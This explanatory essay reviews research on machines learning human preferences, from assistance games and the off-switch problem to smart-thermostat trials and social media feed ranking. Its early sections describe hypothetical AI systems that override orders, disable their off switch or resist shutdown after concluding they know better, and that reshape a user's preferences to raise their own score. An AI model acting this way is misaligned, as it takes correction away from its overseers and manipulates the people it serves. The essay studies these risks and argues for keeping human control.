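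The incentive to obey depends on several conditions. *Human Control* (2023) later proved that a machine playing an assistance game shuts down on request if they all hold. One is that the person never asks for a shutdown without need. Another is that the machine knows everything the person has observed. Ines's phone wouldn't meet this condition if her brother had caught her in the corridor.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a fallible person, infers her preferences from them, and may override orders that seem mistaken. If its model of her is correct, the ideal version of this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Unless she is perfectly rational, it does better, entirely because it disobeys some of her orders.

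When the simulated robot's model omitted something the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than the blindly obedient robot. When the model included irrelevant factors, the robot obeyed more but still did better than the blindly obedient one. A designer who is unsure whether something matters to people should therefore include it in the model. Ines's phone leaves out why she is slow to answer, so it would treat an order to put her brother first as a mistake.

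Milli and colleagues also suggested a trial period. The robot obeys its first orders (ten in their simulation) regardless, and checks whether its own method would have chosen the same actions. If not, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Carey replied that a machine could pass this test and still be dangerous. If it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one that resembles it, it will predict the person's choices perfectly and then carry out the bad one every time. The test still seems worth having, because it catches the more ordinary fault of a missing feature. Milli and colleagues wanted machines eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but to "err on the side of obedience" until their models are better.

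### A machine that has learned enough

A machine can stop deferring even if nobody has made a programming error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as an obstacle to the whole approach. Asking the person looks best in the off-switch game partly because the game leaves out another option, which is to avoid being switched off, gather more evidence, and then act on it. Suppose the phone in the example above can read the brother's later messages and find out for certain who is driving. Acting on that knowledge is worth 6, as much as asking an infallible Ines and more than asking the real one.

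That is harmless when the subject is a meeting. But a powerful machine could treat people's attempts to shut it down as one more observation, update its estimate, and carry on. It might resist before it had learned anything, if it could predict that it would later know better than they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a similar problem. The person's decision about the switch is the only source of information in their game, but a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those, and decide afterwards.

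One reply is that a machine that really has learned what people want does no harm when it stops asking. Some defenders add that the critics want something impossible, a reasoner that keeps accepting correction however much evidence it has. Critics answer that they want an off switch because the learning may go wrong. Arbital grants that a method that reliably learned people's true values would solve the problem, but says that as of 2017 nobody had proposed one that survived criticism. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) makes the same point with a joke about a machine that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The machine is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell recommends, but only about which colour humans like best.

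This makes the objection largely a version of Carey's. If the possibilities the machine considers include what people actually want, it is mostly convenient that it stops deferring, but if they don't, more evidence makes it more confident in a wrong answer. A household assistant usually can't stop anyone from turning it off, so the practical danger at home is smaller and more ordinary. After a year of correct guesses, the assistant no longer asks Ines what she wants, so when she changes her mind in the second year, it keeps acting on her old preferences.

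### Preferences that move

Both sides of that dispute assume that the human has settled preferences to learn. In the basic assistance game, her preferences are fixed before play begins, and she knows them. Ines may want any of at least four things, and some of them change with the day of the week. She may also be unable to rank a meeting that protects her job against an afternoon with her mother, even though she doesn't consider them equal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the game to incomparable options like these. If she has to press a button anyway, a machine that treats her answer as a report of her ranking will infer a preference she doesn't have.

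A machine can also change a person's preferences. Russell calls this an open problem and suspects that feeds trained on clicks already make people more predictable. Carroll and colleagues' *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem. It replaces the usual single reward function, which scores every step, with a family of reward functions, and the machine's actions can affect which one the person holds. The same event can then get one score under the person's old preferences and a different score under her new ones.

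Suppose the phone has two possible plans for Ines. If it leaves her tastes alone, it can satisfy them at a level of 5. If it spends the spring feeding her jokes until she cares about little else, it can satisfy her new tastes at a level of 9, though the result is worth 2 by her old standards. A phone designed to maximise her satisfaction at the end of the year would choose the second plan. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change like this.

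Asking for permission doesn't help much here. By December, Ines will approve of the jokes, and she will be reporting her preferences accurately. Her judgement will be informative, as the off-switch game requires, but the phone will have shaped the preferences it reveals. Judging everything by her January tastes would block the manipulation, but it would also hold her to views she might outgrow for good reasons, such as coming to like her colleagues. Christman's test of autonomy, which asks whether she would object to the change if she saw how it came about, seems more useful than either rule, but it is hard to turn into something a machine can calculate.

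### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects human preferences as the target for alignment. It uses the term "preferentist" for the view that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying them as far as possible, and that AI systems should therefore align with somebody's preferences. The paper argues that rational people need not act as though they were maximising a single expected score. Expected utility theory, which holds that they should, also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so a machine that perfectly served a spiteful person's preferences would meet its standard.

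"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. People already judge one another by the standards of their roles. A good secretary passes on a message from a hospital at once, even if the boss has never shown an interest in such messages, and doesn't try to change the boss's tastes to make the job easier. A phone that met the same standard would serve Ines better than one that had learned from a year of her taps.

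*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops a related view, in which the right standard is roughly what the affected parties would agree to. Working out such an agreement for every decision would take too long, so systems would use quicker approximations. On this view, different kinds of system will probably need different principles.

Role norms have difficulties too. People have had much less time to settle what an AI assistant's job involves than what a secretary's does. Ines may also dislike a standard that other people negotiated, and if she can't depart from it, it restricts her autonomy even while it protects her. A machine that follows norms also still needs to learn preferences. A secretary who followed every rule of the profession but never noticed that her boss hates morning meetings wouldn't be much good. The two approaches combine fairly well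 if norms limit what a machine may do and the machine stays uncertain about preferences within those limits. The limits would rule out the plan with the jokes, however highly Ines came to rate it.

### How far researchers have got

Assistance games have been hard to build because the machine has to plan over everything the person might want and everything her actions might mean. The 2016 work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning showed that the problem is exponentially easier than a general game between two players with private information, but still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described solving such games as intractable until then. It reduced the computation required by another exponential factor, and used a human and a robot preparing a meal together as an example.

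*AssistanceZero* (2025) aimed for a scale closer to that of real requests, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. If all of them were equally likely, it would take more than 1,300 yes-or-no questions to identify one, so an assistant has to learn mostly by watching what the person does. The project built on methods for playing large games and on models of human behaviour. Research in this field often uses Minecraft, a block-building game, as a test bed. A goal in such a game can be very detailed and still be much simpler than a goal in Ines's life, because Ines can change her mind about what she wants.

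*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and each learn as they go. Its algorithms run efficiently, and over time the pair's total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of what the best joint strategy would have achieved in hindsight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

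*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that full planning is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone. It gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. This might work for finding out whether Ines is driving to the hospital at two o'clock, which takes one question, but probably not for deciding how much of her week should go to her family.

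## Smart thermostats: automation and overriding in the home

A thermostat should be one of the easiest machines to teach what people want by having it learn from what they do. It controls only the temperature, people can feel the result within the hour, and a mistake rarely causes more than an uncomfortable evening. In October 2011, Nest released the first mass-market thermostat in the US to use machine learning. It cost $249, while an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40.

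### One turn of the dial

A programmable thermostat follows a schedule that someone enters, while a learning thermostat builds its schedule from the temperature changes people make. The first Nest took about a week to build a schedule and then kept adapting it to later changes, according to *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013). If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, a feature called Auto-Away switched the thermostat to a temperature the owner had chosen for an empty house.

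Nest didn't publish its algorithm, but any algorithm that learns from manual adjustments has to distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones. Suppose Ines heats her flat to 66°F on Tuesday evenings, and one Tuesday she turns the dial up to 70. She may have decided that 66 is too cold, or her mother may be visiting. The turn of the dial is the same in both cases, so the thermostat can use only a general estimate of how often such changes last. Suppose 30% do, and Ines would repeat a lasting change the next Tuesday with a probability of 90% and a temporary one with a probability of 10%. The probability that she wants a lasting change then rises to 79% if she turns the dial up again and falls below 5% if she doesn't.

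But this works only if the thermostat waits before changing the schedule. If it adds 70 after the first evening and Ines wants 70, she has no reason to touch the dial the next week. If she doesn't want 70, she may still leave the dial alone because she is out, or because taking off a jumper is easier. Either way, the thermostat has lost its best evidence of what she wants. Waiting is inconvenient for Ines, though, because she must keep correcting a schedule she has already corrected.

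### What Nest owners could not correct

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households between February and September 2012, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. Most participants liked the Nest, largely because it was much easier to use than their old thermostats. They had more trouble with its learning feature. The version they owned learned their preferences only from the changes they made to the temperature setting, and it gave them no convenient way to mark a change as temporary.

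One man said in February that his Nest thermostat seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, the family had turned the temperature down for her, and the Nest had added the lower temperature to its schedule. "I feel like I've lost control over it", he said. Another owner called his Nest "arrogant" because it didn't stay at the 75 degrees he had set for the evening.

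Participants also struggled to work out what the Nest was doing, so they found it hard to correct. One man was working at home when the temperature climbed to about 80 because Auto-Away had come on. He turned the feature off, but for the next six hours he still walked past the thermostat once an hour to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He regretted turning Auto-Away off but didn't trust it enough to turn it back on.

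Some owners changed their behaviour to suit the thermostat. One erased a "crazy" schedule and started again, adjusting the temperature no more than three times a day so that the Nest would have less to memorise. He was teaching it, as the human teaches the robot in an assistance game, but he had to guess how it learned. Another owner set his schedule by hand because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family, whose temperature choices he thought wasteful. This gave him more control over the thermostat, presumably by reducing his family's.

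Nine participants, many of whom kept regular hours, thought the Nest remembered their settings well enough. Eight thought it learned badly. The sample was too small and unusual to show how common either experience was. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men, and most participants were affluent and good with technology. Still, if software developers couldn't work out how to correct the Nest, better instructions probably wouldn't have been enough for everyone else.

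Yang and Newman suggested letting people flag an exception so that the thermostat would ignore it when learning. On Ines's thermostat, this could be a button marked "just tonight". The button would be simple to build, but Ines might not know that evening whether her mother will start coming every Tuesday. Yang and Newman recognised this and thought people might find it easier to label exceptions afterwards, though it isn't clear when a thermostat should prompt them to do so.

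### Does the automation save energy?

Many of the Nest owners had hoped to save energy, but few could tell whether they had. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) ran two field experiments in California to test whether smart thermostats save energy. They randomly assigned 1,385 volunteer households to keep their old thermostat or be offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat. Installers fitted the new thermostat in 73% of the homes offered one. Users programmed this model themselves, because it didn't learn a schedule from them, and could change the temperature from a phone.

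Over 18 months, the thermostats had no detectable effect on electricity or gas use. The best estimates were a 0.09% fall in electricity use and a 1.70% rise in gas use, whereas engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% and 4.0%, respectively. The gas estimate is precise enough to rule out the predicted saving. Judging by its standard error, the electricity estimate could be off by almost 4 percentage points in either direction, so a 1.3% saving remains possible.

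Brandon and colleagues blamed the users for overriding their own schedules. They examined nearly four million records of heating and cooling activity from 372 of the homes and found that people had programmed sensible schedules. The average cooling setting was 78.8°F, slightly thriftier than the 78°F the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode their schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually in ways that used more energy. Households with thriftier schedules than most used 8 to 19% less gas than the control group, but Brandon and colleagues cautioned that the schedules may not be the cause, since these households may differ in other ways. The old thermostats also didn't record how often people adjusted them, so the experiment can't show how much of the overriding was new.

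The schedule is close to a stated preference, whereas an override is what someone chooses when they are cold. Brandon and colleagues treated following the schedule as the intended use and overriding it as a failure. That makes sense if the aim is to save energy, but the people in the house may see it differently. One of Yang and Newman's participants found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than adjust it. With the Nest, she could easily change the temperature. If that used more electricity, energy use was a poor measure of how well the thermostat served her.

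Automation did better in an experiment in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity at busy times of day. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) studied 2,133 thermostats made by Ecobee. In August 2019, Ecobee encouraged 1,319 of the owners, chosen at random, to sign up for new software with a feature that responds to electricity prices. The feature can cool a home before prices rise, then let it get one to four degrees warmer than the owner's setting while prices are high. Owners set its strength from 1 (off) to 5, and the default is 4.

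Among people who activated the feature because of the encouragement, air conditioners ran 88% less between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., when electricity was most expensive. Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the one the household usually chose, counting it only when a sensor detected someone at home. Discomfort rose by only about a quarter of a degree on average, and nearly all of the increase fell on people who were usually home during the day. Each household saved 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

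People could cancel all of this from the thermostat or their phones, and when they did, the saving more or less disappeared. But they overrode their thermostats on only about 5% of summer days. That isn't directly comparable with the 1.7 overrides a day in California, because Blonz and colleagues counted only overrides during the expensive hours, and left out days when a manual setting was already in force at 10 a.m. The experiments also differed in what they changed:

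| | Brandon and colleagues | Blonz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the household received | A smart thermostat to replace an old one | An automatic feature for a smart thermostat it already had |
| Price of electricity | The same all day | Higher at busy times |
| What adjusted the temperature | The household's own schedule | Software, within limits the household could change |
| What the researchers measured | All electricity and gas used in the home | Mainly how long the air conditioner ran |

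The results don't contradict each other. The Californian thermostat made every adjustment easier, including wasteful ones, and gave people no reason to consider the time of day. The Ontario feature made one small adjustment during the hours when it saved the most money, often while nobody was home. Even in California, homes with smart thermostats used about 4% less electricity than the others on the 18 days when the energy company asked customers to cut back.

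The Ontario result holds only for people who got the feature running, 28% of those Ecobee encouraged. Many of the others probably dropped out because they didn't know the name of their electricity company or what kind of tariff they were on. Of those who enrolled in the wider software package, 72% had the same setting in January as when they signed up. Anyone who felt hot could override the automation in seconds, and people who did change the setting were almost as likely to strengthen the automation as to weaken it. This is fairly good evidence that those who kept the setting didn't mind it, rather than leaving it alone out of inertia.

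### Real controls and placebo controls

Being able to change an automatic decision can also make people more willing to accept it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores and paid them for accuracy. Participants could choose to use a statistical model's forecasts, which were imperfect but usually better than their own. About a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one by up to ten points. In a later experiment, about as many people chose the model when the limit was two points as when it was ten.

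A small amount of control may be enough to persuade people to use automation that helps them, which is good news for thermostat designers. But a company could be tempted to offer only that much and keep the rest. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Control* (2018) that the control may not even have to work. They gave people a social media feed with settings for adjusting it. Some settings worked as labeled, while others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with a feed that had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't turn out as they expected, they often blamed themselves. One of the Nest owners did too. His thermostat stopped learning after he had deleted some old settings, and he told Yang and Newman it was "probably my fault".

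People's sense of agency isn't always so easy to fool. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Bruno Berberian and colleagues had participants supervise a simulated aircraft under different autopilot settings and estimate the time between their action and its effect. That time tends to seem shorter to people who feel that they caused the effect. As the autopilot did more, the estimates grew longer and participants correctly felt less in control. The difference may be that a pilot can see what the aircraft does, whereas someone reading a feed has no other version to compare it with. A thermostat is somewhere in between, because Ines can feel that her flat is cold but can't tell by feel whether the schedule is saving her money.

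The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a different problem with automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder. People can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Their skills also fade without use, so they are out of practice when they have to take over, which is when the work is most difficult.

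At home, lapsed attention is probably a bigger problem than lost skill. Yang and Newman's participants watched their energy records closely at first but lost interest once the schedule seemed settled. One discovered that Auto-Away had been failing for several days during the hottest week, while the air conditioner cooled an empty house. Lost skill matters more in other kinds of work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

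### The Colorado lockout

On Tuesday, August 30, 2022, thousands of people in Colorado tried to turn up their air conditioning but couldn't. They belonged to AC Rewards, a scheme that lets the energy company Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand is high. Xcel had declared an "energy emergency" when a power plant outage in Pueblo coincided with temperatures in the 90s. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that the company confirmed locking 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours. Some said their homes reached 88°F.

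Reports differ on what share of the scheme's members Xcel locked out. Boston 25 News gave 22,000 as the total membership, while KNSI's *22000 colorado xcel energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022) put enrolment at roughly 45,600, which would mean about half were locked out.

Members of Xcel's scheme received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year after that. In return, Xcel could change their thermostat settings on hot days. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) explained that members could normally override the change, but not during an energy emergency. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, stressed that the scheme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control.

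At least some of them didn't know how much. Tony Talarico, who was at his partner's house in Arvada, told Denver7 that they could normally override such a message and that he'd had no idea Xcel could lock the thermostat. His mistake is understandable, because Xcel had never used this power in the scheme's six years and members had reason to think they could always say no. No survey shows how many knew about the exception. The person who joins such a scheme can also easily know the terms when others in the house don't, though the temperature affects them all.

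On a more recent enrolment page, Xcel Energy tells customers that they "stay in complete control" and can opt out of any event at any time. The page may be for another state, since Xcel also runs the scheme in Minnesota, and it doesn't show what people in Colorado read before 2022. But a customer who had read only this page would be as surprised as Talarico was to find the thermostat locked.

Xcel had a serious reason to lock members' thermostats. If demand exceeds supply, the alternative may be a blackout, which takes control away from people who never joined the program. Members are also most tempted to override on the hottest days, so the reduction in demand is least certain then. In Ontario, though, people overrode their thermostats on only slightly more than 6% of days above 80°F, compared with 2.8% of days below 70°F. If Coloradans had behaved similarly, Xcel could have had most of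 the reduction without locking anyone out. They might have overridden more often, because a house at 88°F is much more uncomfortable than one that is a degree or two warmer than usual. Xcel could also have asked members to agree to the lock separately and paid them more for it, so that those who agreed would at least have known about it.

A company can also take functions away without any emergency. On October 25, 2025, Google, which had bought Nest, ended support for the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat, including the model that Yang and Newman had studied. Owners could no longer control these thermostats from their phones, one of the features participants had liked best. They could still set the temperature and schedule on the device itself, because those functions didn't depend on Google's servers.

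## Social media feeds: what people click and what they say they want

A social media company records every post that a person opens, answers or lingers over, which gives it far more evidence of what she wants than a learning thermostat gets from a few turns of the dial a day. Yet in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) observe that many people seem to regret the time they spend on such platforms. They think the problem starts when companies treat what people do as a record of what they want.

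### How a feed puts posts in order

Large platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the likes, replies, clicks and viewing time each post is likely to get from a particular person. For each post, the software estimates the probability that the person will take each action, multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals appear first. xAI's *x-algorithm*, the published code for the main feed on X (formerly Twitter), scores posts this way, using actions that include likes, replies, reposts and clicks. TikTok's ranking also predicted how long someone would watch a video, according to a 2021 report cited in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

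Suppose Ines's feed contains a friend's photograph of a bowl she made at a pottery class and a stranger's claim that nobody in Ines's town can drive. Ines is more likely to like the photograph and more likely to reply to the insult. In March 2023, Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an unofficial reading of Twitter's code.

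| | Photograph | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ines likes it | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that she replies | 1% | 6% |
| Score if a like counts 0.5 and a reply 13.5 | 0.15 + 0.135 = 0.285 | 0.025 + 0.81 = 0.835 |
| Score if both count 1 | 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 | 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 |

With the 2023 weights, the insult ranks first. If a like and a reply count the same, the photograph ranks first, even though the predictions about Ines are the same. The order switches when a reply is worth five likes. The company can't learn from data about Ines how many likes a reply should be worth, so somebody has to decide.

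Outsiders have disagreed about the real numbers. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, cited an interpretation by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a reply was worth 54 likes, twice the calculator's figure. Both figures are far above five, but neither is a safe guide to X today, because platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

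The institute was glad that Twitter didn't seem to count pausing over a post, because a feed that rewards pauses fills up with trashy posts that people can't help staring at. But Twitter may have counted long pauses, since Milli and colleagues list lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes among the ten actions that Twitter predicted in April 2023.

### Two selves and one record of clicks

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a social media company to a party host. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped somebody would take them away. A host who can't tell the difference will make things worse for some guests while trying to please them.

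The model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the post on the screen, and a reflective self, which cares about how the whole session turns out. It generously assumes that the company wants only to make people happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading people rather than from greed.

Each post gives Ines's reflective self an average value of *v* while she still wants to read. It also costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each post, she wants to continue with probability *q*. Once she has had enough, she would like to leave, but each post hooks her impulsive self with probability *p*, and then she reads another one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. On average:

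- number of posts she reads = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- benefit to her = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the posts she wanted, and the second covers the ones she read because she couldn't stop. If *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, a wanted post leaves her one unit better off and an unwanted one leaves her one unit worse off.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts wanted | Unwanted extras | Total read | Benefit |
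|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If the company tries out the second and third feeds, it sees the same improvement in both, from five posts to eight, but one leaves Ines better off than before and the other leaves her with less than half the benefit she used to get. Looking at the whole spread of session lengths instead of the average doesn't always help either. If we swap the two probabilities in the third feed, so that *q* is 0.75 and *p* is 0.8, short and long sessions occur as often as before, but the benefit falls from 2 to 0.

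The company might then keep making the feed more moreish, since longer sessions look like success. At ten posts, the feed does Ines no good. If it gets any more moreish, her reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. The company sees a keen user who was reading more every month suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

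Engagement is sometimes a good guide to what benefits users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it comes close to maximising benefit if no post strongly tempts people to keep scrolling and all posts have about the same value. If posts differ in value, maximising engagement can favour less useful ones, even without that temptation. For example, a long series of instructional videos may hold people's attention for longer than one short video that would have solved their problem, but do them less good.

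To find out which kind of feed it has, a company could ask a small number of people after each session whether they were glad of the time they spent on it. If satisfaction rises with the length of the session up to a point and then falls, the posts are probably valuable but hard to stop looking at. The company might then offer reminders to take a break, which could help a lot if people struggle to leave the feed but would do little if they leave it easily.

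The model shows that the two cases can look alike, but it doesn't measure how often they do. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. Frankfurt would probably agree, because the reflective self resembles his second-order volitions, but Ines might not. If she enjoys the jokes at midnight, it isn't obvious that her disapproval at breakfast reflects the real Ines any better than her enjoyment does.

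### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

For an audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Milli and colleagues asked people directly what they wanted to see. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, judging what the author felt, what they felt themselves, whether a political tweet attacked the other side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

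The comparison with the latest tweets matters because if Ines follows angry people, her feed will be angry however it is ranked. The ranked tweets were angrier than the latest tweets by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings usually vary), and by 0.75 SD among political tweets. Readers felt angrier too, by 0.27 SD over all tweets and 0.37 SD for political ones. Ranked tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD, and left readers thinking worse of those opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, since a company wants its users to come back. Readers did report slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

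People liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the latest ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so on politics what people said they preferred didn't match how they behaved.

Another study compared X's ranking with people's values rather than their opinions of individual posts. Volunteers filled in a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. According to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*, posts from the accounts they followed reflected those values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against them.

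One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new feed might therefore do more to confirm what people already believed.

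A small change largely fixed this. Many tweets had the same score, and when Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, people saw much less of that hostility and no more of their own side than before. Both results are tentative, because the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. Respectful tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They gave their reactions straight after each tweet, so the audit can't show whether any of the anger lasted.

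### Are clicks more honest than answers?

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that people answer surveys in ways that make them look good. Ines makes a good impression by telling a researcher that she would like more science and less gossip, but she has little reason to fake her clicks, because they use up her evening. Surveys also produce far less data, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. A company that ranked by survey answers alone might end up with a feed that people approve of but rarely open. The Twitter audit gives this view some support, since for tweets in general the ranking chose slightly better than chronological order did.

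But in the audit, attacks on the other party stayed about as common when tweets were chosen using people's answers. If people had been flattering themselves, as this defence predicts, they would surely have asked for fewer attacks to appear tolerant.

Whether behaviour is hard to fake also depends on the behaviour. Buying a house shows a good deal about what someone wants, because they have to give up so much else for it. Reading one more post takes only a few seconds, and people usually do it on impulse, before they have thought about whether they want to. Ines can spend a whole evening on her feed this way without ever deciding that she would rather do that than something else.

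Some behaviour is more deliberate, such as opening the app after a week away. In the two-selves model, the reflective self makes that choice, so a company can learn something about benefit to users from how many return that it can't learn from how long they stay. In practice, habit probably makes this distinction less clear. A company could also use people's answers about what they want to correct what it infers from their clicks. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method of this type, which counts passive engagement only to the extent that it matches and helps predict what people say they value.

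### Experiments that changed the ranking

Evidence that a feed contains angry posts doesn't show that the order of posts changes anyone's attitudes. Researchers used to need a platform's cooperation to test whether it does. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, researchers gave people chronological feeds or fewer posts from like-minded sources, among other changes, and found no effect on political polarization. More recently, researchers have worked without the platform's help by using browser extensions that rearrange a feed before it appears on screen.

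*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X with 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the results the next year. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of the average feed. For a week, a browser extension moved such posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups saw their usual feeds.

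People who saw fewer of the posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The true effects could be anywhere from near zero to about twice as large as these estimates. In answers to questions placed within the feed, anger fell by 5 points out of 100 among people who saw fewer of the posts and rose by 5 among those who saw more, but the difference had gone by the final survey. Neither change to the feed measurably affected how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted.

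About three quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. This helps the experiment, because people who don't know what is being tested can't easily give the answers the researchers hope for. But it is also a concern, because a company could make the same change to everyone's feed, and most people wouldn't know that it had slightly changed their opinion of half the country.

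Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of Americans who used these sites on a computer. The team randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five new rankings, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

| Ranking | What it did | Results |
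|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change in partisan hostility |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | Hostility fell by 0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No significant change in hostility; people reported worse experiences (0.064 SD) |
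| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | No significant change in hostility; people spent less time on X |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed | Hostility fell by 0.044 SD; people reported worse experiences (0.068 SD) |

Across all five rankings, hostility fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence didn't measurably change. Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, but their result is more convincing because it agrees with that of Piccardi and colleagues. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce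 Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the Facebook and Instagram studies found no effect mostly because they tested different algorithms.

The effects on use were tiny. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. X's own ranking therefore wasn't the best one available for maximising time on the site, at least on computers. Changing their feeds may affect use less than companies fear.

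The drop in people's ratings of their experience is harder to dismiss. Add News, which had the largest effect on hostility, also had the largest effect on how unpleasant people found their feeds. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is upsetting and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Participants consented to the study as a whole, but a platform that adopted Add News for everybody would replace one objective its users hadn't chosen with another. The new objective may be better for the country, but it wouldn't give Ines any more control over her feed.

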